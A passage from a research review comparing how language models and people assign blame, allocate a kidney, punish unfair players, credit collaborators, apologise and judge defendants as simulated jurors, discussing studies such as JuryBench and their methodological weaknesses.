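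Raimondi and colleagues describe their runs as a way of exploring the range of one model's answers, but their significance tests use the 283 runs as the units of analysis. For a general claim about models, the real sample size is closer to three, the number of model families. All three families show the same change after fine-tuning, which is more persuasive than any of the significance levels.

Some researchers still find such ratings informative. Dillion and colleagues think models can help pilot scenarios and form hypotheses, and Schröder and colleagues agree, provided the results are checked against people. Harding and colleagues object that if every new result needs that check, researchers might as well ask people in the first place. This is a good argument against substituting models for participants, but it is weaker when the model itself is under study. A company that lets a model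 judge its users needs to know how that model answers, whether or not it resembles a person. Almeida and colleagues study models in their own right, using psychologists' methods while staying neutral on whether models have minds. Agreement with people may also be the wrong target. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that evaluations concentrate on matching human judgments and may miss the moral reasoning a model needs in real use.

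The gap between a model's ratings of two versions of a vignette under the same prompt is also more trustworthy than a claim that its average rating is above or below people's. A prompt that pushes the model towards high numbers will tend to raise its ratings of both harmful and helpful side effects, so subtracting one from the other largely cancels the increase. This works less well near the ends of the scale. Fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B already rates harmful side effects at 9.92 out of 10, so a prompt that pushed its ratings upwards would mainly raise those for helpful side effects, making the gap look smaller than it is.

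## Experiments in which blame costs someone something

A blame rating doesn't affect the person being rated, so it is weak evidence of how a model would treat that person if it could give them something or take something away. Several recent experiments give models that choice. In one, models decide who receives an organ. In others, they can pay to punish a cheat, hand out a bonus or make up for a betrayal.

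### One kidney, two patients

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) describes two patients who need the same kidney. Whichever patient doesn't get it will probably die within a year. They differ only in that Patient B drinks heavily, abuses drugs, smokes or eats badly, any of which can contribute to kidney failure. The researchers tested 12 models from five developers, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They ran seven of the models both with and without extended reasoning (working through a problem before answering), for a total of 19 configurations. Each configuration responded to every version of the case in 10 separate sessions.

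Hosseini and colleagues adapted their vignettes from *Should Responsibility Affect Who Gets a Kidney?*, a 2024 study by Chan and colleagues, and used its published averages as the human figures instead of recruiting people themselves. Samples in such studies are mostly Western and educated, and views about who deserves what vary between cultures.

In the first experiment, the kidney has already gone to Patient A because of Patient B's behaviour. The model rates how responsible Patient B is for the behaviour, for the kidney failure and for missing the transplant, from 1 (definitely no) to 5 (definitely yes). Patient B stopped the behaviour after the diagnosis in half of the versions and continued it in the rest.

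| Patient B is responsible for... | People | Reasoning models | Non-reasoning models | Change if B stopped: people | Change if B stopped: all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the behaviour | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.45 | −0.08 | −0.11 |
| the kidney failure | 3.94 | 3.91 | 3.66 | −0.33 | −0.46 |
| missing the transplant | 3.56 | 3.55 | 3.23 | −0.79 | −0.89 |

Models and people rate the behaviour almost identically (4.43 across all models, 4.42 for people). Reasoning models also match people on the other two questions, while non-reasoning models assign somewhat less responsibility than people do.

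In the second experiment, respondents choose whether the kidney should go to Patient A, Patient B, or one of them at random. Patient B has stopped in every version, and the doctor thinks a relapse is unlikely and expects both patients to live equally long. That leaves no medical reason to prefer Patient A, so anyone who does is holding Patient B's past against them.

People gave the kidney to Patient A 67.6% of the time and to Patient B 3.2% of the time, and otherwise left it to chance. Reasoning models chose Patient A in only 9.4% of their answers and non-reasoning models in 24.7%. Across all the models, 82.6% of answers left the choice to chance. Models also agreed more strongly than people that deciding on the basis of Patient B's behaviour would be unfair (5.6 compared with 3.9, on a scale from 1 to 7). Hosseini and colleagues call this the judgment–consequence gap, because the models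 agree that someone is responsible but this doesn't affect what they give that person.

Few of the models are close to the averages. Llama 4 Scout gave Patient A the kidney almost every time and never chose at random. GPT-5.4-mini came closest to people overall, but it picked Patient B, whom hardly any people chose, in about a fifth of its answers. Five of the seven models that ran in both modes chose Patient A no more than 5% of the time in either mode.

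The format also contributed to the high rate of random choice. In the main runs, a model worked through a whole series of cases in one conversation, as Chan's participants had done in one sitting. When the researchers put each question in a fresh conversation, random choice fell from 83% to 64%, and more answers went to each patient. The lower rate is still far above that among people, but the drop suggests that a model that has chosen at random a few times tends to keep doing so.

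### Patients who stopped and patients who did not know

Models and people credit reform similarly. Quitting after the diagnosis hardly changes whom they hold responsible for the drinking or smoking, which had already happened, but it makes both groups less inclined to hold Patient B responsible for missing the transplant. The vignettes mention no apology or regret, so this result doesn't show how either group credits remorse.

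However, reform did not help Patient B much when people had to allocate a kidney. Every Patient B in the second experiment had stopped drinking or smoking, but people still chose Patient A two-thirds of the time. Models were more lenient than people toward a reformed patient, at least in allocating kidneys, which bears on how they might treat job applicants with a criminal record who have not reoffended. Hosseini and colleagues didn't ask models to allocate a kidney when Patient B was still drinking or smoking, so it is unclear how much of this leniency depends on reform.

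The second experiment also varied what Patient B could have known. In one version, both patients knew that the behaviour could cause kidney failure. In another, they didn't know but could easily have found out. In the third, they didn't know, had no easy way of finding out, and lived among people who didn't know either.

| | People, average of all three versions | Models, patients knew | Models, patients could not easily have known |
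|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding on B's behaviour would be unfair (1–7) | 3.90 | 5.30 | 6.21 |
| B is responsible for the behaviour (1–7) | 5.95 | 6.38 | 3.87 |
| B is responsible for the kidney failure (1–7) | 5.17 | 5.07 | 2.08 |
| Missing the kidney is B's own fault (1–7) | 4.84 | 3.82 | 1.45 |
| Kidney goes to A | 67.6% | 24.2% | 7.5% |

The version in which the patients knew the risk gives the clearest evidence of a gap between judgment and consequence. In that version, models held Patient B at least as responsible for the behaviour as people did, and about as responsible for the illness, but chose Patient A for the kidney far less often. Averaged over all three versions, models assigned less responsibility than people did, so part of the overall difference in who gets the kidney could come from a difference in judgment.

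People's answers barely depended on what the patients knew. The largest difference between versions was 0.61 of a point, on the question about fault. This is odd because a person's beliefs explained half the variation in blame in Cushman's experiments. Perhaps people reasoned that a smoker who has never heard about the risk to kidneys still knows that smoking is unhealthy. By that reasoning, the models' ratings seem to fall too far. Someone who chose to smoke is responsible for smoking whether or not they knew about this particular risk, but the models' average on that question dropped from 6.38 to 3.87.

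Models made similar judgments of patients who knew and patients who could easily have found out. They also made similar judgments of patients who had been falsely reassured and patients who could not have known, and it made little difference whether the reassurance came from a person or an AI system. Hosseini and colleagues point out that people have unequal access to good health information, so a model that judges this way will be more lenient towards patients from poorly informed communities.

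The paper also concludes that models are much less willing to say "fault" than "responsible", and connects this with Malle's separation of causal judgment from blame. But the two words appeared in different experiments. In the fault experiment, Patient B had always stopped and sometimes could not have known the risk, and both facts lower models' ratings. For patients who had stopped, models rated responsibility for missing the transplant at 2.92 out of 5, which is 48% of the way up the scale. For patients who had stopped and had known the risk, they rated fault at 3.82 out of 7, or 47% of the way up. The choice of word therefore seems to have mattered little. Models still assigned less fault than people did in the fault experiment.

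### Equal treatment or trained avoidance

Hosseini and colleagues think the models, like some egalitarian philosophers, follow a principle of equal treatment under which past conduct doesn't weaken a person's claim to care. A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning has taught models to avoid any answer that might look discriminatory. Hosseini and colleagues accept that training probably contributes, but argue that it can't explain everything.

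Part of their case is that extended reasoning widens the gap. It raised the models' ratings of responsibility for the illness by 0.36 points and for missing the transplant by 0.56, bringing them closer to people's, but random choice also rose from 81.5% to 88.0%. If models were choosing at random because they had not thought about the case, more thinking should have made random choice less common. However, most of the rise came from two models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's choices of Patient A fell from 32.8% to 1.7%, and GPT-5.4-mini's from 58.9% to 46.1%. The other five hardly ever chose Patient A even without extended reasoning, so their choices had little room to change.

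The researchers also examined the reasoning that five of the models wrote out in 450 trials. In 279 of these, the model rated Patient B as highly responsible and still chose at random. In 97% of those 279, the model acknowledged the responsibility and gave fairness as the reason for setting it aside. This rules out that the models overlooked Patient B's conduct. It is weaker evidence about where the preference came from, since a model that had learned to avoid discriminatory answers would probably justify itself in the same words. The high ratings of unfairness are weaker evidence for the same reason. The researchers also sorted most of the explanations by keyword search, and the option of deciding randomly almost implies "fairness".

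A smaller test with five of the models varied the wording of the random option. The models chose "decide randomly" 79.3% of the time, "leave it to chance" 77.8% and "flip a coin" 73.5%. When the option was "decline to choose", they still took it 59.1% of the time. The drop of about 20 points from "decide randomly" suggests that giving each patient an equal chance has some appeal of its own. But declining to choose gives neither patient a chance, so a judge committed to equal chances has no obvious reason to prefer it.

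Models are sometimes willing to choose between patients. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, models rarely flipped a coin to decide between patients who differed in age, general health and number of dependants. A few models also became more willing to pass over a smoker when smoking made an operation riskier, though there was no reliable shift across all the models. Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning always chose at random when the patients needed a kidney or a lung cancer drug, but gave a hip replacement to the non-smoker 85% of the time.

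So the models seem to object specifically to holding past conduct against a patient. This may be both a principle and an effect of training, since training could have instilled the principle. Comparing pretrained models with their fine-tuned versions, as Raimondi and colleagues did for the Knobe effect, would show when the preference appears. Other cases could also help distinguish a principle from a habit of avoiding sensitive topics such as health. The habit should matter less when the wrongdoer is a stranger who has cheated somebody out of money.

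### Paying to punish an unfair split

Economists use a game in which a bystander can give up some of their own money to punish someone who has treated another person unfairly. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,017 Chinese adults with four models in such a game. Two players earn 30 points together, and the first decides how to divide them, keeping between 15 and 20. The bystander has 10 points and can accept the split or punish the first player. Punishing costs the bystander between 0 and 9 points, depending on the round, and takes away everything the first player has. Each participant played 60 rounds, one for every combination of split and cost, with new players each time. Each model played all 60 rounds 1,017 times, once for each participant, with a prompt that gave it that participant's age, gender and scores on five psychological questionnaires.

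The models punished more often than people. Liu and colleagues report that the odds of punishing (the chance of punishing divided by the chance of not punishing) were 11.7 times as high for OpenAI's o3-mini as for people, 34.8 times as high for GPT-3.5 and 44.9 times as high for DeepSeek-R1. If a person had a 20% chance of punishing in some round, these ratios would give o3-mini a chance of about 75% and the other two about 90%. DeepSeek-V3 also punished more than people, but its published odds ratio doesn't match the coefficient it should be calculated from, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

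People punished more as the split became more unfair and less as punishing became more expensive. Models mostly reacted to whether the split was unfair at all. Their punishment rate jumped when the split went from 15–15 to 16–14, and stayed high for more unfair splits. Cost generally affected them less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when it cost more. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, responded more to cost than the other two did, though still less than people did.

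The design probably exaggerates the gap, because after seeing each split, people and models had to report how positive or negative they felt, and how strongly. Liu and colleagues found that this question led to more punishment. It had about the same effect on o3-mini as on people, a larger one on DeepSeek's models, and a very large one on GPT-3.5, where it might account for the whole difference from people. They take the effect as evidence that something like emotion guides the models' choices. A simpler possibility is that the question draws attention to the unfairness. People who solved a sum at the same point in the game did not punish more, so the interruption doesn't explain the effect, at least in people.

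Models also do not always differ from people. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, ran nearly the same game with 54 people and five models. DeepSeek-V3 punished most and largely ignored the cost, while Qwen-2.5-7B rarely punished. On average, people punished about as much as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which is hard to reconcile with the very large gap that Liu and colleagues found between people and GPT-3.5.

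All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers would be unlikely to choose any of them today. Newer studies suggest that models still punish readily, though these studies use a different game. Each player decides how much to put into a common fund that benefits everyone, and can then pay to take points away from others. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), models paid to punish in a median of 97% of runs, although two Qwen3 models never did. The more a model spent on punishment, the further its contributions to the fund tended to fall, with a rank correlation of −0.84 across 11 models. Punishment may have discouraged contributions, or models may have punished more because contributions were falling.

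Some models also punish the wrong players. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that models tended to punish players more if they contributed more, except for a 32-billion-parameter model, which punished those who contributed less. The amount of punishment a model received in one round was almost unrelated to the amount it gave in the next, so the models weren't taking revenge for earlier punishment, as people sometimes do when they punish generous players. The option to punish slightly reduced contributions among these models, whereas it sustains cooperation among people.

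### A patient and a cheat

It is unclear why models readily punish someone for keeping 16 points out of 30 but do not count a smoker's past against them. The studies tested different models, and the punishment games with a human comparison are older. Age is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because models also often paid to punish in 2026.

The options on offer may matter a great deal. In the game with a bystander, a model must either punish or accept an unfair split, but the kidney case has a neutral option, which most models take even when it is called declining to choose. A model may also infer from the word "punish" what that option is for. Passing over Patient B is a penalty too, but the question doesn't describe it as one.

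One person might lose a few points and the other might die, but Hosseini and colleagues' other medical cases are evidence against the stakes explaining the difference. Random choice was still the most common answer for a lung cancer drug that adds up to ten weeks of life and for a hip operation that relieves pain. But every medical case involves much more than a few points in a game, and no experiment has tried a trivial treatment, so the stakes haven't been ruled out.

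A more promising difference is that the cheat took something from someone else, whereas the patient mainly harmed themselves. In Malle and colleagues' account, blame begins when someone violates a norm, and it is debatable whether eating badly violates one. People who pass over Patient B may simply think that whoever took the risk should bear the consequences, and may not mean it as punishment.

The two results could also come from a single preference for equality. A judge who cares mainly about treating people alike would punish any unequal split and insist on an equal chance. This would explain why models react so sharply to a split of 16 to 14. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) provides some further support. Participants judged a person who either had or had not used statistics about groups to guess about individuals, then decided how much money to give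 that person. Claude was harsher than people on the person who used the statistics and kinder to the one who treated everyone alike. People also gave less money to the person who used the statistics, a median of 0 cents out of a possible 30, compared with 15 for the other. Claude and GPT-4o gave either nothing or exactly 15 cents every time, the same all-or-nothing pattern as in the punishment game.

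None of this is a direct test, which would require giving the same models a cheat and a patient, with and without a neutral option. Hosseini and colleagues suggest another variation, framing the decision as a legal one, because legal responsibility normally carries a penalty.

### Dividing credit between collaborators

A preference for equality can't be the whole story, because models will reward people unequally when one has contributed more. Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, in *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, described a game show in which two contestants try to lift a heavy box. Each has a strength, which is the most force they could produce, and an effort, which is the share of it they use:

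force = strength × effort

Suppose two contestants try to lift a box together and fail. One has a strength of 10 and uses 30% of it, while the other has a strength of 4 and uses 75%, so both produce a force of 3. People blamed the stronger contestant more, because that contestant was holding back. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini blamed both about equally. When two contestants tried equally hard, people blamed them about equally, but the models blamed the weaker one more.

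When asked to hand out bonuses, the models again went mainly by force, while people went by effort. A formula using only force correlated at .71 to .95 with the models' bonuses, and one using only effort correlated at .97 or .98 with people's. Both models and people gave smaller bonuses when the lift failed.

Simple agreement scores would have hidden much of this. GPT-4's ratings of credit for a successful lift correlated at .90 with people's, because force and effort often go together. The correlation for blame after a failed lift was only .46, and for GPT-4o-mini it was slightly negative. These GPT-4-era models' ratings seem not to have reflected what a person could have done, which is central to how people assign blame. The result may not hold for newer models.

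### Apology and compensation between models

People often forgive a wrong more readily when the wrongdoer gives something up to apologise. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect in GPT-5.5, Mistral Large 3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Two copies of the same model received the result of an imaginary previous round, decided whether to apologise, saw each other's messages, and chose whether to cooperate in the next round.

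GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always apologised after betraying a partner and rarely after being betrayed. Mistral was equally likely to apologise in both cases. When a betrayer's apology cost nothing, GPT-5.5 then cooperated 96% of the time and Gemini 99%, while their partners cooperated 66% and 46% of the time, respectively.

In a second experiment, a player who apologised could also take over some of the other player's penalty. The betrayed player had a penalty of 10 points and the betrayer had none, so taking over 5 points would make them even. The table covers only betrayers who apologised and took over some of the penalty.

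| Model | Apologies with compensation | Average transfer | Betrayer then cooperated | Betrayed partner then cooperated | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 36% | 43% | 21% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 60% | 3% | 3% |

When copies of the same model played each other, cooperation always resumed after compensation for GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but seldom for Claude or Mistral. With Claude, both players cooperated more often after apologies without compensation, in 9 of 16 cases. The models chose when to pay compensation, so these figures cannot show that it had any effect. For GPT-5.5, there was also only one apology without compensation for comparison. The experiment had no human players, so it shows how much the models differ from one another,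 but not whether they forgive more or less than people.

### Making a model more forgiving

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, tried to control forgiveness directly by changing the activations of a small model, Qwen 2.5-7B. They collected answers that the model gave when told to offer second chances and answers it gave when told to be wary of people who had done wrong. Subtracting the average activations of the second group from those of the first left a list of numbers, x, that stands for the difference between the two attitudes. They then added a multiple of it to the model's activations, a, at layer 20 of 28 while the model played games:

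new activations = a + βx

A positive β should make the model more forgiving, and a larger β should have a stronger effect. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated how forgiving the answers sounded.

Steering towards forgiveness raised the ratings in every game, but it often made the model's choices less forgiving. In one game where this happened, another player has taken an extra $15 from a shared pot, and the model can pay $5 to make that player lose $15. In another, the model decides how much of $100 to entrust to a partner who kept everything last time. With strong steering, the model wrote warmly about rebuilding confidence but sent the partner only about $30, as a cautious first step. Without steering, it was more inclined to sympathise with the partner's difficulties and to invest in the hope of a good return.

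Sun and Zhang saw a milder form of this when they steered the model towards altruism and asked how much it would pay someone it had caused to lose $100. At the strongest setting, its answers scored three times as high for altruism as without steering, but its payments rose by only half.

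## Simulated jurors and the defendant who says sorry

In the kidney case and the punishment games, nobody disputed what the person had done. But a defendant may apologise before anyone has decided whether she is guilty, so her apology can be evidence against her as well as a reason for mercy. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) asked models to act as jurors and judge such defendants. This is the most direct test so far of how models respond to remorse in someone accused of a crime.

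### The same case with and without a statement

Wu's JuryBench test contains 500 criminal cases that GPT-5.4 wrote to be open to dispute. In one, a woman's partner dies of a single stab wound after a late-night argument in her apartment. Her fingerprints are on the knife, but it came from her kitchen. Her partner had apparently sent her threatening messages, no camera recorded the fight, and the neighbour who saw them arguing gave inconsistent descriptions.

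Each case comes with two alternative defendants, one who fits a stereotype and one who goes against it. GPT-5.4 also wrote each defendant a statement of about 15 sentences, intended to win an acquittal. The woman in the apartment says that she was terrified, that she is "sorry beyond words", and that she reacted when her partner came at her with a bottle. A practising lawyer reviewed the material, sent 67 cases back for rewriting, and rated every statement from 1 to 5 for emotional force and for remorse.

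Twenty models then judged the cases, each playing 12 jurors whose invented profiles run from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. Every juror judged each defendant with and without the statement, and either acquitted or chose a charge from a list. The lawyer had given each charge a severity score, from 0 for not guilty to 15 for the gravest offences, with anything above 5 counting as a felony. The statement effect is the difference between a juror's two verdicts:

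statement effect = severity without the statement − severity with it

Suppose that manslaughter scores 9 and negligent homicide scores 6 (invented numbers). One juror convicts the woman of manslaughter if she stays silent and of negligent homicide if she speaks. The statement effect is 9 − 6 = 3, which is positive because speaking helped her. Another juror acquits her if she stays silent and convicts her of manslaughter if she speaks, so the effect is 0 − 9 = −9. Three jurors of the first kind would cancel out one of the second.

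The cases were as disputable as Wu intended. The most common verdict in a case accounted for 64.5% of the verdicts on average, and only 3 of the 500 cases produced a unanimous result. But the paper's total of 432,000 decisions doesn't match its description of the experiment. Twenty models, 12 jurors, two defendants and two versions make 960 verdicts per case, or 480,000 in all. A total of 432,000 would fit 18 models or 450 cases. The mismatch may be a slip, and the averages for each model could still be right, but it leaves some doubt about how many verdicts went into them.

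### Most verdicts did not change

The table gives results for seven of the 20 models. Its last column covers 25 cases that Wu also gave to lay participants.

| Juror | Average statement effect, all cases | Milder with statement | Harsher with statement | Unchanged | Average statement effect, 25 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.55 | 15.0% | 5.3% | 79.7% | +0.50 |
| Grok-4.3 | +0.31 | 18.7% | 12.2% | 69.1% | −0.31 |
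| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.05 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 85.5% | −0.58 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.11 | 8.8% | 9.0% | 82.2% | −0.65 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.28 | 11.8% | 14.3% | 73.4% | −0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.39 | 7.9% | 13.7% | 78.5% | −0.87 |
| Qwen3 | −0.59 | 11.2% | 18.9% | 69.9% | −0.92 |
| Lay participants | – | – | – | – | −0.29 |

Depending on the model, 68% to 86% of verdicts stayed the same when the defendant spoke. Speaking hurt the defendant on average in 15 of the 20 models, but the effect was small, at about −0.11 on a 15-point scale across all 20. Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts became milder slightly more often than harsher, but the harsher changes were larger, so its average is just below zero.

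Wu compares the models' unchanged verdicts with research in which roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of jurors kept their first opinion. The resemblance may be superficial, because the models judged the two versions separately and, unlike the jurors, had no earlier judgment to revise.

Some of the changes may also have had nothing to do with the statement. JuryBench doesn't have the same juror judge the same version twice, so we can't tell how often a verdict would have changed anyway. Random changes would make verdicts milder about as often as harsher, which is roughly the pattern for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. They are a poor explanation for Qwen3, whose verdicts became harsher far more often than milder.

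For a human comparison, Wu asked 12 Americans without legal training to judge 25 of the more common and comprehensible cases. They chose a verdict, read the defendant's statement and chose again. Their verdicts became harsher 16.5% of the time and milder 13.3% of the time, and the average statement effect was −0.29. The 20 models averaged about −0.34 on the same cases. Twelve of them reacted more harshly to the statements than people did, and the other eight reacted either less harshly or favourably.

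The human figure is very uncertain, even though it looks close to the models'. If each person judged each case once, about 50 verdicts became harsher and 40 became milder, a difference that chance could easily produce. Unlike the models, the participants also knew their first answer when they gave their second. And the 25 cases aren't typical of the full set. On average across the models, speaking hurt defendants about three times as much in these cases, and with Grok-4.3 it hurt them here but helped them in the full set. People might therefore have reacted differently to the other 475 cases.

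The statement effect measures how sensitive verdicts are to the defendant's statement, not how much blame they assign. Wu doesn't report how severe people's verdicts were overall, so JuryBench can't show whether the models convict more readily than people do, or convict of more serious crimes.

### Remorse, emotion and shared background

A statement can affect a juror in several ways, and Wu used a regression to separate three of them:

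statement effect = α + β₁ × emotional force + β₂ × remorse + β₃ × background fit

Each of the three factors is measured in standard deviations from its average, so the β coefficients are comparable. If β₂ is 0.2 and the other two factors stay the same, a statement one standard deviation more remorseful than average goes with a verdict 0.2 points milder. A negative β₂ means more remorseful statements go with harsher verdicts. The constant α is the statement effect when all three factors are average.

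Background fit is the product of two scores, each running from −5 to +5. One is the juror's ideology, which is positive for liberals. The other is a prediction of whether liberals or conservatives would feel closer to the defendant. A juror at +3 and a defendant at +4 have a fit of 12, while a juror at −4 and the same defendant have a fit of −16.

Greater remorse went with milder verdicts in a sizable minority of the 20 models, including DeepSeek's and Google's, and with harsher verdicts in Grok and a few GPT models. It made no clear difference in half of the models. Emotional force helped the defendant in a modest majority. Background fit had the most consistent effect, with a statistically significant benefit in most models and no significant harm in any.

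The 12 lay participants tended to give harsher verdicts after more remorseful statements (β₂ = −0.17) and milder verdicts after more moving ones (β₁ = 0.17). Both results are only just statistically significant. Wu left background fit out of this analysis because nearly all the participants described themselves as politically moderate. If the result for remorse is right, the models that give milder verdicts for remorse are more lenient than people at this stage of a trial.

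The finding about background partly reflects the instructions. GPT-5.4 wrote the jurors' profiles under instructions to make some suggest more prejudice than others. It also drafted the closeness scores, and an expert trained in sociology corrected 51 of them. The prompt for the verdict then stated that the models' "role background may affect" their decision, so a model that favours defendants like its character is following that hint. A company that asks a model to judge a complaint would not normally give it a character to play, so the result is weak evidence of whom the model would favour there.

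Models may also be poor at imitating particular people. In *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, Harrington and Stillwell (2026) asked models to invent realistic jurors and got a 102-year-old marine biologist and DJ, as well as Michael Scott, the manager in the television comedy *The Office*. They also recruited hundreds of people to rate how incriminating four pieces of evidence were, from 0 to 10, and asked three models to answer as people with the same sex, ethnicity, politics, income and education. People's ratings differed from the group's mean by 2.03 points on average, while the models' answers differed from the ratings of the people they were imitating by an average of 2.52 points for GPT-4.1, 2.93 for Gemini 2.5 and 3.36 for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude and Gemini were especially inaccurate when they played jurors who were poor, less educated, Black or Hispanic.

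### When "sorry" counts as a confession

The models had to give a short reason for each verdict, and in some of these they treated remorse as an admission. Wu found phrases such as "Though feeling regretful, he did admit" in many of the reasons from models that remorse made harsher. In a bribery case, a Claude Haiku 4.5 juror acquitted the defendant when he was silent but convicted him when he spoke, citing "his own admission" along with the financial evidence. Lay participants, too, most often explained a harsher verdict by saying that the remorse was evidence of guilt.

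Other jurors found the remorse unconvincing. One GPT-4o Mini juror changed its verdict from not guilty to guilty, giving as its reason that the defendant's privileged position made him less sympathetic despite his regret. Statements that helped the defendant often did so by supplying a defence. A Gemini 3 Flash juror acquitted a woman accused of hiding a murder weapon after she said she was protecting her family from retaliation. Wu selected all these examples, and a model can give a plausible reason that played no part in its verdict.

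The stabbing case shows why an apology is hard to separate from the rest of a statement. Without the statement, a juror could doubt that the woman held the knife during the stabbing, since nobody saw it happen and her fingerprints would be on the knife anyway. She removes most of that doubt by saying that she reacted to an attack and is sorry that her partner died. Even without an apology, the concession would count against her and the claim of self-defence would count in her favour. Comparing her statement with silence therefore measures the combined effect of the concession, the self-defence claim and the apology.

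The regression doesn't solve the problem, because Wu measured remorse but did not vary it independently. A defendant whose statement scores 5 for remorse has probably accepted more responsibility and said less in her own defence than one whose statement scores 1. The ratings came from one lawyer, whose instructions defined the top score as "strong remorse, accountability, and moral reflection". The coefficient for remorse may therefore partly measure how much the defendant admitted. A cleaner experiment would keep the facts and the defence identical and add or remove only the expression of regret.

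Wu also tried a larger regression that allows the factors to strengthen or weaken one another. There, remorse by itself has a negative coefficient in 18 of the 20 models, and the combination of remorse and emotional force has a positive one in 17. Wu concludes that remorse can backfire on its own but tends to help when it is part of a moving statement. The negative coefficients are weak evidence that remorse backfires on its own, because they describe a statement with an emotional force of zero, and the lawyer's scale started at 1. The positive coefficients are more informative. They suggest that remorse helps more, or hurts less, as the statement becomes more moving, although the result is statistically significant in only eight models.

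The prompt may also explain some of the difference between the two verdicts. When there was a statement, Wu instructed the juror to "especially consider" it and mentioned that a statement might influence perceived remorse and intent. Wu removed these instructions when there was no statement.

Harrington and Stillwell's results give reason to doubt that the harm comes simply from models taking confessions too seriously. Their study used redacted confessions from Supreme Court cases. Claude Sonnet 4 rated them 2.34 points less incriminating than people did, while Gemini 2.5 rated them 0.81 points more incriminating. In JuryBench, defendants' statements hurt them on average with all three Claude models and helped them most with Gemini 3 Flash. The studies don't contradict each other, because the model versions and tasks differ, but a model that gives a confession little weight in one setting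 may still judge a defendant more harshly for speaking in another.

JuryBench ends with the verdict, but remorse may lighten a defendant's sentence even when it makes her seem guiltier, as van Doorn and Kunst (2025) note in *The ‘emotional defendant effect’*, a review of 32 experiments. In *Effective connectivity and criminal sentencing decisions*, all participants, both lay people and legal experts, reduced the punishment for remorseful defendants in five fictional murder cases. A model that convicts remorseful defendants more readily might still sentence them more lightly than unrepentant defendants.

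### A mock trial for sexual assault

JuryBench provides only a small human comparison. *LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappalà and colleagues, 2025) provides a better one for verdicts in general, though not for remorse. It repeated a 2023 experiment by Fraser, Pica and Pozzulo with GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of which are now old models.

The original participants read an eight-page transcript of a sexual assault trial. It had 24 versions, which combined four facts about the case:

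- the defendant was Black or White;
- he was a landscaper or a dentist;
- one person or five people accused him;
- the accuser reported the assault after 5, 20 or 35 years.

Sun and colleagues gave each version to each model 32 times, which produced 2,304 responses. Each response included a probability of guilt from 0 to 100 and a verdict.

The models rated the defendant more likely to be guilty than people did (63.6 compared with 58.8), but convicted him much less often (21% compared with 49%). Sun and colleagues infer that the models required stronger proof. In some explanations, the models wrote that a not-guilty verdict doesn't mean the defendant is innocent.

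The models' answers also varied much less than people's, which affects how many answers pass any given cut-off. The standard deviation of the probabilities was 2.7 for Claude, 9.6 for GPT-4o and 11.8 for o1, compared with 22 to 32 for people. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the conviction rates imply that people convicted above about 59 and the models above about 71. With people's cut-off, the models would have convicted roughly two-thirds of the time. This rough calculation treats the three models as one, but it supports the idea that the models applied a higher standard of proof.

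Claude's verdicts partly explain the low conviction rate. Sun and colleagues report no significant difference between the models' verdicts, but in their detailed results Claude's odds of convicting are only about 1–2% of o1's. Claude must therefore have acquitted almost every time, and the two OpenAI models must have convicted in around 30% of their answers, which is still well below the rate among people.

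Models and people were both harsher on White defendants and on defendants with five accusers. The models' odds of convicting a White defendant were 1.58 times their odds of convicting a Black one, and having five accusers rather than one raised their odds of convicting by a factor of 18. With an overall conviction rate of 21%, that corresponds to convicting about 3% of the defendants with one accuser and 39% of those with five. Sun and colleagues call the reasoning behind the harsher treatment of defendants with five accusers a fallacy. That seems too strong, because five independent accusations are some evidence of guilt, though courts often restrict evidence of other offences for fear that jurors will give it too much weight.

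The defendant's job and the delay in reporting affected the models' verdicts but had no reliable effect on people's. The models convicted the dentist slightly more often than the landscaper, and they convicted more often when the accuser had reported the assault after 5 years than after 35.

To try to explain these differences, Sun and colleagues had the models answer nine questions before giving a verdict, such as how credible the defendant was and how closely the defendant resembled a typical sex offender. The models rated White defendants as more typical and less credible, which partly accounts for the racial difference. They also rated memories of more recent events as stronger, which partly accounts for the effect of the delay. Answering the questions could have influenced the verdicts, but a pilot study without them produced similar results, with a conviction rate of 26%.

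Sun and colleagues reported different results when they gave a model two transcripts side by side that differed in a single fact. GPT-4o and o1 then showed no racial bias, and Claude mostly refused to choose between the defendants. On social status, o1 consistently rated the landscaper as more likely to be guilty than the dentist, although the dentist had fared worse across the three models when they were given one transcript at a time. Testing a model for bias with paired cases could therefore miss a bias that affects its verdicts on single cases, or find one in the opposite direction.

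### Apology letters written with AI

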